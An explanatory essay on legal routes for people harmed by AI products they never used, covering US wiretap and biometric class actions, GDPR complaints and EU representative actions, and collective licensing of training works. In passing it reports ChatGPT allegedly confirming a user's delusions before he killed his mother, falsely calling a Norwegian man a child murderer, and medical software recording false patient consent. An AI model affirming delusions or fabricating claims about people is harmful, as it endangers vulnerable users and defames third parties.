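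The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), from 1967, requires consent from everyone in a conversation. Section 631 covers intercepting a message in transit, section 632 covers recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation, and section 632.7 covers recording calls on mobile or cordless phones. Under Penal Code section 637.2, victims can collect $5,000 per violation, or three times their losses if that is more. They don't need to have lost anything to sue, and they can also ask for an injunction.

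The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers biometric data, including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get written consent. It can't sell the data. Victims can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees, and a court can order the company to stop. The consent rule applies to "a person's or a customer's" data, so it also covers people who aren't the company's customers.

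In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. The hamburger chain White Castle, which had scanned its workers' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. If a tool captures a guest's voiceprint in twenty meetings, the guest can now claim $1,000 or $5,000 once, rather than for each meeting.

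BIPA also exempts state and local agencies, contractors working for those agencies, many financial institutions, and data captured from patients in a health care setting. And a company may not be liable to a non-user if it can't identify him from the scan. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued because Facebook had scanned his face in photographs that his friends uploaded. The trial judge doubted that Illinois could have expected a company to get consent from total strangers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law does protect non-users, but it still ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta. It found that the numbers Facebook's software computed from a non-user's face could not identify him, so they were not a biometric identifier.

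### The guest on an Otter call

Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter's note-taking tool. According to his complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), the tool asked only the host for permission to record, and might not ask anyone if the host had linked a Zoom account to Otter. Otter could email participants a warning before the meeting, but only if the customer turned that option on. The complaint contrasts this with Read.ai, a rival whose tool lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording, even without an account.

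Otter said in its privacy policy that it trained its AI on "de-identified" recordings and on transcripts, which might contain personal information. It told customers to make sure they had permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Brewer's lawyers argue that Otter was shifting its own legal duty onto its customers. They also doubt that removing names makes a recorded conversation anonymous.

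Brewer's proposed class excludes Otter's account holders and any host who authorised the tool. These are the people most likely to have accepted Otter's terms, so the remaining class consists almost entirely of non-users. He asked for money and for an order making Otter stop collecting class members' conversations and destroy what it had collected. The damages could be large. Otter passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in March 2025, and 20,000 violations at California's rate would cost it that much.

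Three more suits followed within weeks, and Mealey's *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns* (2025) reported in October that a judge had combined them as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. The combined complaint added to Brewer's claims. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the tool also took screenshots and made voiceprints to recognise the same speaker in different meetings.

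In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the main claims. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) lists these as the claims under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and BIPA. Otter had argued that nobody had suffered a concrete injury, an argument that would have ended the case in federal court if it had succeeded. Lee found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was enough of an injury for the case to proceed.

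Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had broken computer-hacking laws by getting into participants' devices, and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs try again. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. What a person could reasonably expect depends on the meeting, who was in it and whether they noticed Otter in the list of participants. If those differences outweigh what the plaintiffs have in common, the judge may later refuse to certify a class for damages. Lee was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, so she has not found that Otter did anything wrong.

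### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Most of the legal argument is about whether Otter is a tool the host uses or a separate listener. A person can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, and taping a call doesn't bring the tape recorder's manufacturer into it. Otter said its software was likewise a service working for the host. The plaintiffs said the company itself was listening, because the audio went to its servers and it used the audio for its own purposes.

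Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes two approaches that judges have taken under CIPA. Some ask whether the vendor is merely an "extension" of one of the parties, like a tape recorder. Others treat the vendor as a third party if it has the "capability" to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

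The early rulings came from cases about call centres. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose software listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agent. Judge Rita Lin adopted the capability approach in February 2025 and let the case proceed. Judge Susan Illston did the same that August in a case about ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for restaurants including Domino's, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reported. A judge in San Diego also adopted the approach in November, in *Valencia v. Invoca*, though Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, note that the plaintiffs there also alleged actual use. The plaintiffs in the Otter case alleged actual use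 too, and that allegation made Otter look like an eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee's ruling rested on the allegation that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its models.

These approaches give companies reason to make different changes. If only actual use counts, a vendor can protect itself by no longer training on its customers' calls. If capability is enough, the vendor would have to build a product whose data it cannot reach, perhaps by processing everything on the host's own computer. The capability approach is better for plaintiffs, but it gives a company less reason to stop training on calls, which is the easier change, because it could still lose.

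Federal law is less promising. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient sued because the phone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026 because the Wiretap Act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. RingCentral sold an "AI-powered" phone service, so analysing calls with AI was part of its ordinary business. This seems backwards for non-users, since the more a company builds its product around analysing calls, the stronger its defence becomes. Farley and Saladrigas, who defend companies in privacy cases, expect plaintiffs to favour places with a state law such as CIPA.

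The other federal obstacle is the host's consent. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, the plaintiffs argue that this consent doesn't count because Otter had a tortious purpose, which was to take people's conversations to train its models for profit. But Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) points out that the federal appeals court for the western states requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. Lee let the federal claim proceed anyway, though it may still fail when the plaintiffs have to prove that purpose.

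### Software that nobody else can see

Otter joins a meeting under its own name, but Granola, another note-taking company, captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, so nothing appears on anyone else's screen. Its website advertised this with the line "Other people in the room won't know it's there," which the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, quotes against the company. She says she was on a Teams or Zoom call with a Granola user and had never used the product or agreed to its terms.

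Granola can warn other people on a call with a chat message or a watermark, but both are off by default. Model training is on by default for its free and business plans. Customers can turn training off, but guests on their calls can't. Barnes & Thornburg report that Granola says it can't extract data from a model after training. A guest who wins in court two years later may therefore get money and a warning message on future calls, but the model will still have been trained on what she said.

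*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) regards the case as a new step because the earlier plaintiffs had at least chosen to phone the business that used the software. The case also includes a federal wiretap claim, which *Ambriz* did not. Because the plaintiff lives in Florida, she may struggle to represent people across the country under California law if the federal claim fails.

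In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the plaintiff phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She alleges that the agent took down her name and card number and that SoundHound kept the conversation to improve its models. She heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but her lawyers argue that she wasn't told a separate AI company would use the call for its own purposes. They quote SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence of this use. They also rely on section 632.7, which applies to mobile calls even if the conversation isn't confidential, so she doesn't have to show that her order was private.

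Her lawyers brought only state-law claims, in a state court. Bleicher and Landis (2026) suggest in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the lawyers were trying to avoid the stricter federal rules on standing. In July 2026, a judge had just applied those rules to dismiss *Thele v. Google*, a case over AI features that Google had turned on in Gmail, Chat and Meet. She dismissed it partly because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. She also held that they couldn't seek an injunction, since they could turn the features off themselves. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. A guest recorded by Granola can't turn it off, so she should be better placed to seek an injunction, though she would still have to show that she is likely to be recorded this way again.

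Non-users also have an advantage on the issue of consent. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a user lost his case because he had agreed to Meta's data practices when he opened his account. Meta can't easily use that defence against people who walked past someone wearing its camera glasses. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of buyers suing over the alleged use of private videos for training have added claims for bystanders.

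Patients choose their doctor but not the software that records their appointments, and in Illinois, BIPA's health care exemption may exclude them. Two California suits allege that doctors recorded appointments without permission and that the software then wrote in the patients' notes that they had consented. If so, those notes are false evidence against the patients' claims.

### Clearview's two settlements

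Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photographs from the web without asking anyone and converted the faces into numerical faceprints, so that a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. Its customers are mainly police forces and government agencies, and almost everyone in its database is a non-user.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Its co-plaintiffs were groups that work with survivors of abuse, immigrants and sex workers, who are in particular danger from a tool that can identify any stranger. The suit was not a class action. The organisations wanted Clearview to change its conduct and did not seek damages for millions of people.

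Clearview settled in May 2022 and agreed never again to give most private companies in the United States access to its faceprint database. For five years it would not sell to anyone in Illinois, including the state and local police, and it would try to filter out photographs from Illinois. It would also stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Illinois residents could block their faces from search results, but they had to send Clearview a photograph to do so. The company did not have to delete its database or stop copying photographs elsewhere, and it kept its government customers outside Illinois.

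A separate set of class actions, covering people across the country whose faces were in the database, went before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in the federal court in Chicago. Clearview could not afford the usual cash settlement, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company for the class. The stake was worth $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. The class would receive money if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of the company's revenue up to September 2027, or sell the stake.

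The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the class might never receive any money and that nothing in the settlement stopped Clearview from doing what it had been sued for. Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. The alternative was probably worse financially for the class, because a large judgment might have bankrupted the company and left class members competing with other creditors for what remained. The database would have been one of the few valuable assets to sell.

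But the settlement gives the class a financial interest in Clearview's success. For every $100 million the company gains in value, the class's stake gains $23 million, and Clearview becomes more valuable mainly by selling more searches of people's faces. The revenue option has the same effect, since it pays the class a share of those sales.

I would not expect this to change how victims feel, because the sums are small. If a million people made claims and shared the money equally, each would get about $52 before fees, and doubling the company's value would add only another $52. The effect on their representatives is more serious. The official who manages the stake has to get as much money as possible for the class, and lawyers who take a percentage also gain from a higher price. The people best placed to press Clearview for restraint therefore have a reason not to. Control over the business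 might have made up for this, but the class did not get any.

### When someone else's chatbot conversation leads to harm

Wiretap and biometric laws cover what a company takes from people, so they do not help someone injured by a chatbot user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed Soelberg's delusions for months, including his belief that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him.

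Adams took no part in those conversations, so OpenAI can't easily argue that she accepted its terms. Causation is a harder problem for her estate. It has to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with, that the product was defective, and that the defect helped cause a killing by another person.

Those issues are also why this is an individual suit. Otter's tool allegedly did much the same thing to everyone on a call, whereas each death or injury involving a chatbot has its own conversations, medical history and chain of events, so few questions would have the same answer for every member of a class. A class action is also less necessary, because a wrongful death claim can be worth enough for a lawyer to take it on its own, which mostly removes Olson's problem.

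An individual suit can still seek changes to a product that millions of people use. Adams's estate asked for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards to ChatGPT. The estate also says that OpenAI would not hand over the full conversations, which the estate could obtain through discovery. Without a lawsuit, a non-user's family has no obvious way to find out what a chatbot told the person who hurt their relative.

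### Which cases changed a default or a data practice

Clearview changed its sales practices before either settlement. An early class action in Chicago had asked for an immediate injunction, and in May 2020 BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had told the court it was cancelling the accounts of all its non-government customers. It was trying to show that an injunction was unnecessary. The ACLU's settlement then made most of that promise enforceable in court. The later class settlement added money, but no new limits on collecting or searching faces.

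The best example of a lawsuit changing a default was brought by Facebook's own users. In a $650 million settlement under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), approved in 2021, Facebook agreed to turn face recognition off for users who had not opted in, and to delete class members' faceprints unless they consented to keeping them. That November, it announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's faceprints. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the shutdown, as regulators and campaigners were also pressing the company.

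The note-taking cases have not produced anything comparable. Judges have decided only whether claims can proceed, and have not ordered Otter or the call centre vendors to change their software. Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers from meetings. This protects the guests at those meetings, and it may worry vendors more than a distant trial because they lose customers.

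A settlement could go further. Emailing every guest before a meeting would cost Otter little, since the option already exists, and Read.ai's tool already lets guests stop a recording. Leaving guests' speech out of future training would cost more, and retraining existing models without it would cost even more. If the plaintiffs' lawyers have to trade some of these demands for a larger payment, they would probably drop retraining first.

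## Complaints and group claims under European data protection law

The European Union has a general data protection law, whereas Americans who sue over a recording or a face scan depend on a few statutes that happen to cover it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable living person, whether or not that person is a customer.

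### Rights that need no account

Anyone whose personal data a company holds can ask it for a copy, tell it to correct mistakes or, in certain circumstances, to erase the data, and object to some uses. The company normally has a month to respond. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can go to court, or complain free of charge to a national data protection authority, which can demand documents, impose fines and order the company to stop using the data.

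These rights work well for a customer database, where an employee can look up a name and change an address, but poorly for AI training. A training set may mention the same person on hundreds of web pages, sometimes by a nickname, and the finished model has no entry for that person that anyone could edit.

A company that doesn't need to identify the people in its data doesn't have to gather more information just to answer their requests, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities work together. If the company doesn't know whose data it has, it can refuse requests for access, correction or erasure unless the person supplies enough detail for it to find them. This exemption doesn't cover the right to object.

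### Training without consent

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but a developer that scrapes the web would have to ask everyone whose data it might collect. Most such developers rely on "legitimate interest" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sets out three conditions for this basis: the company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's; it must need the data for that purpose; and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh that interest. The last condition is called the balancing test. The developer applies it itself, and a regulator or court may check the result later.

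Safeguards can decide whether a developer passes the balancing test. The law firm REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists several, including leaving out pages behind a login, publishing the sources and offering an opt-out registry. A voice-cloning tool trained with no safeguards would fail the test. Developers therefore have a reason to collect data more carefully before anyone complains.

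People's reasonable expectations also count. The law firm Slaughter and May notes the EDPB's view that, after several years of generative AI, people may now be aware of what can happen to data they publish online. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the more companies scrape, the more people expect it and the weaker their objections become. It also fits non-users badly, since a man may know that public posts end up in training sets and still not expect a former colleague to write a post about his illness.

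### How a non-user objects

To object, that man first has to find out that the post exists and that a developer trains on posts like it. He then has to find the developer's form or privacy address, show who he is and point to the data. Article 21 of the GDPR also requires him to give grounds relating to his "particular situation", so a general dislike of AI may not be enough. The developer then has to stop using his data unless it can show compelling reasons that override his.

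The hardest part of complaining, for a non-user, is finding out that a developer has their data. A company that gets data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to tell them, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum posts and only has to put a notice on its website. In another, a developer collects recent discussions among 5,000 people in a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, and has to tell each of them. So the duty to notify people individually is weakest when a developer scrapes data about the most people, and a non-user has little reason to read the notice on the developer's website.

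The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend publishing the scraped web addresses in a searchable form, which would help people who know which pages mention them. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The guidelines don't cover a company's use of data from its own platforms.

Meta notified account holders in its apps and by email about its AI training on Facebook and Instagram posts. It acknowledged on its privacy pages that it might also use information about people without accounts, for example if they appeared in someone else's photograph, but it had no account through which to notify them.

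Even a successful objection may achieve little. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) published the outcome of one account holder's complaint. The company searched its training data for the person's verified email address and did not find it. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account, but the promise did not cover models it had already trained. A non-user has no account to exclude, so a company would have to identify them in other people's posts, perhaps by a name they share with hundreds of others.

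### Associations that act for other people

Few people will complain or sue alone, so Article 80 of the GDPR lets them mandate a non-profit association to do it on their behalf. A country may also let associations act without a mandate, which is more useful to people who don't know they are affected. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Meta, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an association could sue without identifying anyone whose data was at issue. But Article 80 does not let associations claim compensation for people who haven't given them a mandate.

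The Representative Actions Directive (Directive 2020/1828) goes further by requiring every EU country to let approved associations seek injunctions and compensation for consumers when a company breaks any of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR. Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added the Act to that list. An association can therefore sue over an AI system that breaks the Act even if the breach doesn't involve personal data. Some of the Act's duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed several of its deadlines in July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

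The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It should cover a person in the background of a holiday photograph, but it may not cover an illustrator whose portfolio a developer scraped or an employee recorded in a work meeting.

| | US class action | EU representative action |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | A few affected people, through their lawyers | An approved association or public body |
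| Who pays for the case | Usually the lawyers, in return for a share of the money | The association, or an outside funder where national law allows it |
| Costs after a defeat | Each side normally pays its own | The loser normally pays both sides' |
| Who is included in a claim for money | Everyone who doesn't opt out | Each country chooses opt-in or opt-out, but residents of other countries must opt in |
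| Money | Fixed sums per violation under some laws | Compensation for actual harm |
| Injunctions | Available, but they produce no fund to pay the lawyers | Available without a mandate or proof of loss |

The American system is far stronger for winning compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR doesn't entitle anyone to compensation unless it harmed them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made claims easier the next year by accepting loss of control over one's data as harm, but suggested that about €100 might be enough compensation for it.

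Suppose a million people each have a claim for €100 and an even chance of winning. In an American class action, lawyers who take a quarter of the recovery can expect €12.5 million. In Germany, people have to sign up, and an outside funder can take no more than 10% of the proceeds. If 5% sign up, the funder can expect €250,000 but has an even chance of having to pay both sides' costs. Few investors would accept those terms, so associations rely on donations or public money, and it makes more sense for them to ask for an injunction than for damages.

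### The attempt to stop Meta in Cologne

In spring 2025 the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to get such an injunction before Meta started training. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May. The court ruled on 23 May, four days before training was due to begin, when Meta could still have dropped the plan. By contrast, the writers who sued Anthropic had to wait until years after the downloads for a ruling.

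BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports the association's argument that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest. The association also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. PwC Legal explains that an association can sue over breaches of the act because German law treats it as a consumer protection law.

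The court rejected both arguments after the quick review usual in urgent cases. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta needed large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. In the balancing test, the court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and to remove direct identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. Users had also had time to object or to make their posts private. On the Digital Markets Act, the court held that putting posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set did not combine data about any particular user.

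The judges recognised that public posts would contain information about third parties, including children, and that some of it would be sensitive, but they did not think this outweighed Meta's interest. This is the weakest part of the ruling for non-users, because the most important safeguards were for account holders, and the man whose colleague wrote about his illness can't make her post private.

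The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing and consistent with the regulators' assessments. Those regulators had already affected Meta more than the lawsuit did. Meta had planned to start training in June 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission ordered a halt, though formally Meta agreed to pause at the Commission's request. The Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. It then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024. Meta improved its notices and objection form and added filters, and training began about eleven months late.

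Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner planned to ban Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. The commissioner dropped the plan after the Cologne ruling. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May and threatened a collective action, but Meta began training on 27 May. That August, another German court rejected a Dutch foundation's application to stop the training because it found no urgency.

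The Cologne court ruled only on the request for an urgent injunction, so a full trial could in principle end differently. By then, though, the models would already have been trained on the posts.

### ChatGPT and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025).

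Holmen found the false answer about himself while using ChatGPT, but his claim doesn't depend on his being a user. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The answer would have been just as false if a neighbour had asked the question, though Holmen might then never have heard about it.

noyb (2025) complained for him to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, under an Article 80 mandate. It wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, so that it would stop producing such errors. In an earlier noyb complaint, about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had answered that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

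The complaint then moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI had switched its European services to an Irish company in February 2024. In *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, ITPro interpreted the switch as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. noyb's case log shows the Irish regulator as lead authority by 30 June 2025. The case was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb.

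The delay is unsurprising given the Data Protection Commission's workload. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and 11,734 concluded. Many people had used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. The Commission's 295 staff also supervised many of the world's largest technology companies. According to the law firm Maples Group, the Commission had 87 formal inquiries in progress at the end of the year.

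ChatGPT no longer repeats the false story about Holmen. noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web, so the original error may still be in the model. That makes little practical difference to Holmen while search works. But no authority has decided whether a developer must correct a model that produces false statements about someone, so the next person in his position will have to file a new complaint.

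### Can a regulator order a company to delete a model?

Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities restrict or ban the use of personal data and order a company to erase it. In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB said that if a developer had trained a model on data unlawfully, an authority could order it to delete the training set or even the model, provided this was proportionate. The EDPB added that if a company has made the model truly anonymous, unlawful training does not necessarily make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

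There is no widely reported case of a European authority ordering a developer to delete or retrain a major generative model. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar on a smaller scale in 2021, when a settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

European regulators have had more success in stopping a service or a planned use of data. Italy's authority suspended ChatGPT in spring 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI made several changes, including a form that let people in Europe object to training on their data even if they did not use ChatGPT. This is one of the few cases where a regulator won something specifically for non-users. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models, and X agreed to stop using the posts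 it had collected that summer. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training the following year.

Authorities have good reason to act before training ends. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the EDPB now openly accepts that developers can't easily remove what a model has learned. After training, a regulator may have to choose between imposing a fine or an output filter, neither of which changes the model, and destroying a system that cost hundreds of millions of euros to build. One person's objection, or even a model's false output accusing someone of murder, is unlikely to make destruction proportionate.

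The Irish regulator therefore does much of its work before products launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss planned products with its staff, who try to influence the design before any personal data is processed. The timing is very good for non-users, but the people whose data would be processed do not take part in the discussions and have to trust the regulator to anticipate their objections.

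### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to write AI training into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that companies would still have had to pass the balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object.

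At first the member states rejected the clause, in an April 2026 draft that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described. But Ireland revived it in September, after taking over the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate. It did so despite objections from Schrems and from teachers' unions in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes the clause, now as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets, according to Cornelißen.

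None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in October, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old data about people who were never a company's customers. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, and the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal basis. On the wording that Cornelißen describes, "automatically" seems too strong. But objectors would find it much harder to argue that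 AI training isn't a legitimate interest in the first place, which was one of the consumer association's arguments in Cologne, and they would have to win on the balancing test instead.

The right to object may matter more to non-users. Under the Commission's version, the man in his colleague's post could have objected without giving a reason. The Council's version refers to the existing right in Article 21, so he would still have to explain what is particular about his situation. The Article 21 right would apply even if the new article did not mention it, as noyb points out.

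The Council would also allow sensitive information, such as health data, to remain in training sets if a developer had collected it only incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. Under another new article, 25a, data stripped of names and other direct identifiers would no longer count as personal data for a company that can't work out who the people are. If a developer bought posts in that form, the man would have no right to object to its training on them, although the seller might still know who he was.

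## Collective licensing of works used to train AI

Under the GDPR, the man whose illness appeared in a colleague's post has some say over it because the post is about him. The colleague has a separate claim because she wrote it, and copyright generally lets a writer decide who may copy her work. In principle, a developer could ask her permission and pay her. But she can't afford to negotiate the terms, and the developer won't do so with millions of people over tiny sums.

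Collective management organisations license the works of many rightsholders together and divide the fees among them. Radio stations have licensed music this way for about a century. Several of these organisations now offer licences for AI, but very few developers are known to have bought one for training.

### From mandate to payment

Rightsholders first give the organisation a mandate to license particular uses of their work. Songwriters often hand over a broad set of rights when they join a music society, but some societies, including STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters and music publishers, ask again before licensing songs for AI. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* explains that members must register their works with Sureel, a company that tries to work out which songs influenced an AI-generated track. Registered works are closed to training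 until their owners opt in.

The organisation then sets a tariff, which may be a fixed annual fee or a share of the developer's revenue. The tariff often includes a minimum fee, so that a developer with no revenue still pays. In many countries, a developer that thinks the tariff is too high can challenge it before a tribunal or arbitration board.

A developer that buys a licence pays a fee and reports which works it has used and how much it has earned. A radio station can identify the works from its playlist. A model developer can list the works in its training data, but it can't easily tell which of them contributed to a particular output. STIM's *License for AI services* therefore requires the developer to have an approved outside company, such as Sureel, analyse the music it generates and report the results to STIM.

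Finally, the organisation deducts its costs and divides the rest. STIM splits the training money equally among all the works in the licence and gives the money from generated music to the works that influenced that music. STIM calls the second method "relatively new and untested". Where the analysis of influence isn't reliable, STIM will divide the money according to how the developer used the works in its training data.

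### What reaches an author

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot company earns €500 million a year in one country and buys a licence for three million books at 2% of that revenue, so it pays €10 million. The organisation keeps 10% for its costs, which leaves €9 million, or €3 per book. If authors and publishers share the money equally, the author gets €1.50 per book, and a novelist with four books gets €6 a year.

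In general, an author receives

*k* × *s* × (1 − *a*) × *t* × *R* / *N*,

where *k* is the number of her works in the licence, *s* is her share after the publisher's, *a* is the fraction that goes on administration, *t* is the tariff, *R* is the developer's revenue and *N* is the number of works in the licence. The payment is small mainly because *N* is so large. Even a 30% tariff would bring the novelist only €90. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, at about $3,000 per work, may have led some authors to expect far more. At that price, three million books would cost $9 billion, many times what this company earns in the country.

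Still, €6 is more than she would get by negotiating alone. If each individual contract cost the two sides €50 in staff time, three million contracts would cost €150 million, fifteen times the total fee.

### Who can say no

Under a voluntary licence, the organisation can license only the works of people who have authorised it to do so. An extended collective licence also covers similar works by people who never joined, unless they opt out. The Nordic countries introduced these licences in the 1960s, partly so that broadcasters wouldn't have to trace every rightsholder whose work they wanted to use. Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use in return for payment.

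| Type of licence | Whose works it covers | Can a rightsholder refuse? | Can the organisation refuse a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Those of people who gave a mandate | Yes, by not joining | Usually, but some countries make it license anyone on reasonable terms |
| Extended | Those of members, and similar works by non-members | Yes, but non-members have to opt out | Usually, with the same exception |
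| Statutory | All works that the law includes | No | No |

Extended licences help authors who have never heard of the scheme, because the organisation can collect money for them and try to find them. But these authors may never hear of their right to refuse, like members of a class action who miss the deadline for opting out.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* says that Spain was the first EU country to attempt an extended licence designed for generative AI. The government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations strongly opposed it.

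### Which schemes have customers

GEMA, which represents songwriters and music publishers in Germany, introduced a licensing model for generative AI in September 2024 and says it was the first collecting society in the world to do so. Under the terms in GEMA's *Two components*, an AI company serving the German market would pay 30% of its net income from the service, wherever it trained the model, with a minimum payment that depends on how much music the service generates. Songwriters would also get a share when someone later earns money from that music, for example by putting it on a streaming platform. This share would be at least as large as the one for music written by people. GEMA's description names no company that has accepted these terms.

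In September 2025 STIM gave a licence to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Euronews reported that STIM signed on behalf of its 100,000 members, but the licence covers far less than all their work. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license*, STIM was testing its terms on "a deliberately limited repertoire". The deal shows that a developer can build a product on licensed music, but it is little evidence of what a company that has already trained on unlicensed music would accept.

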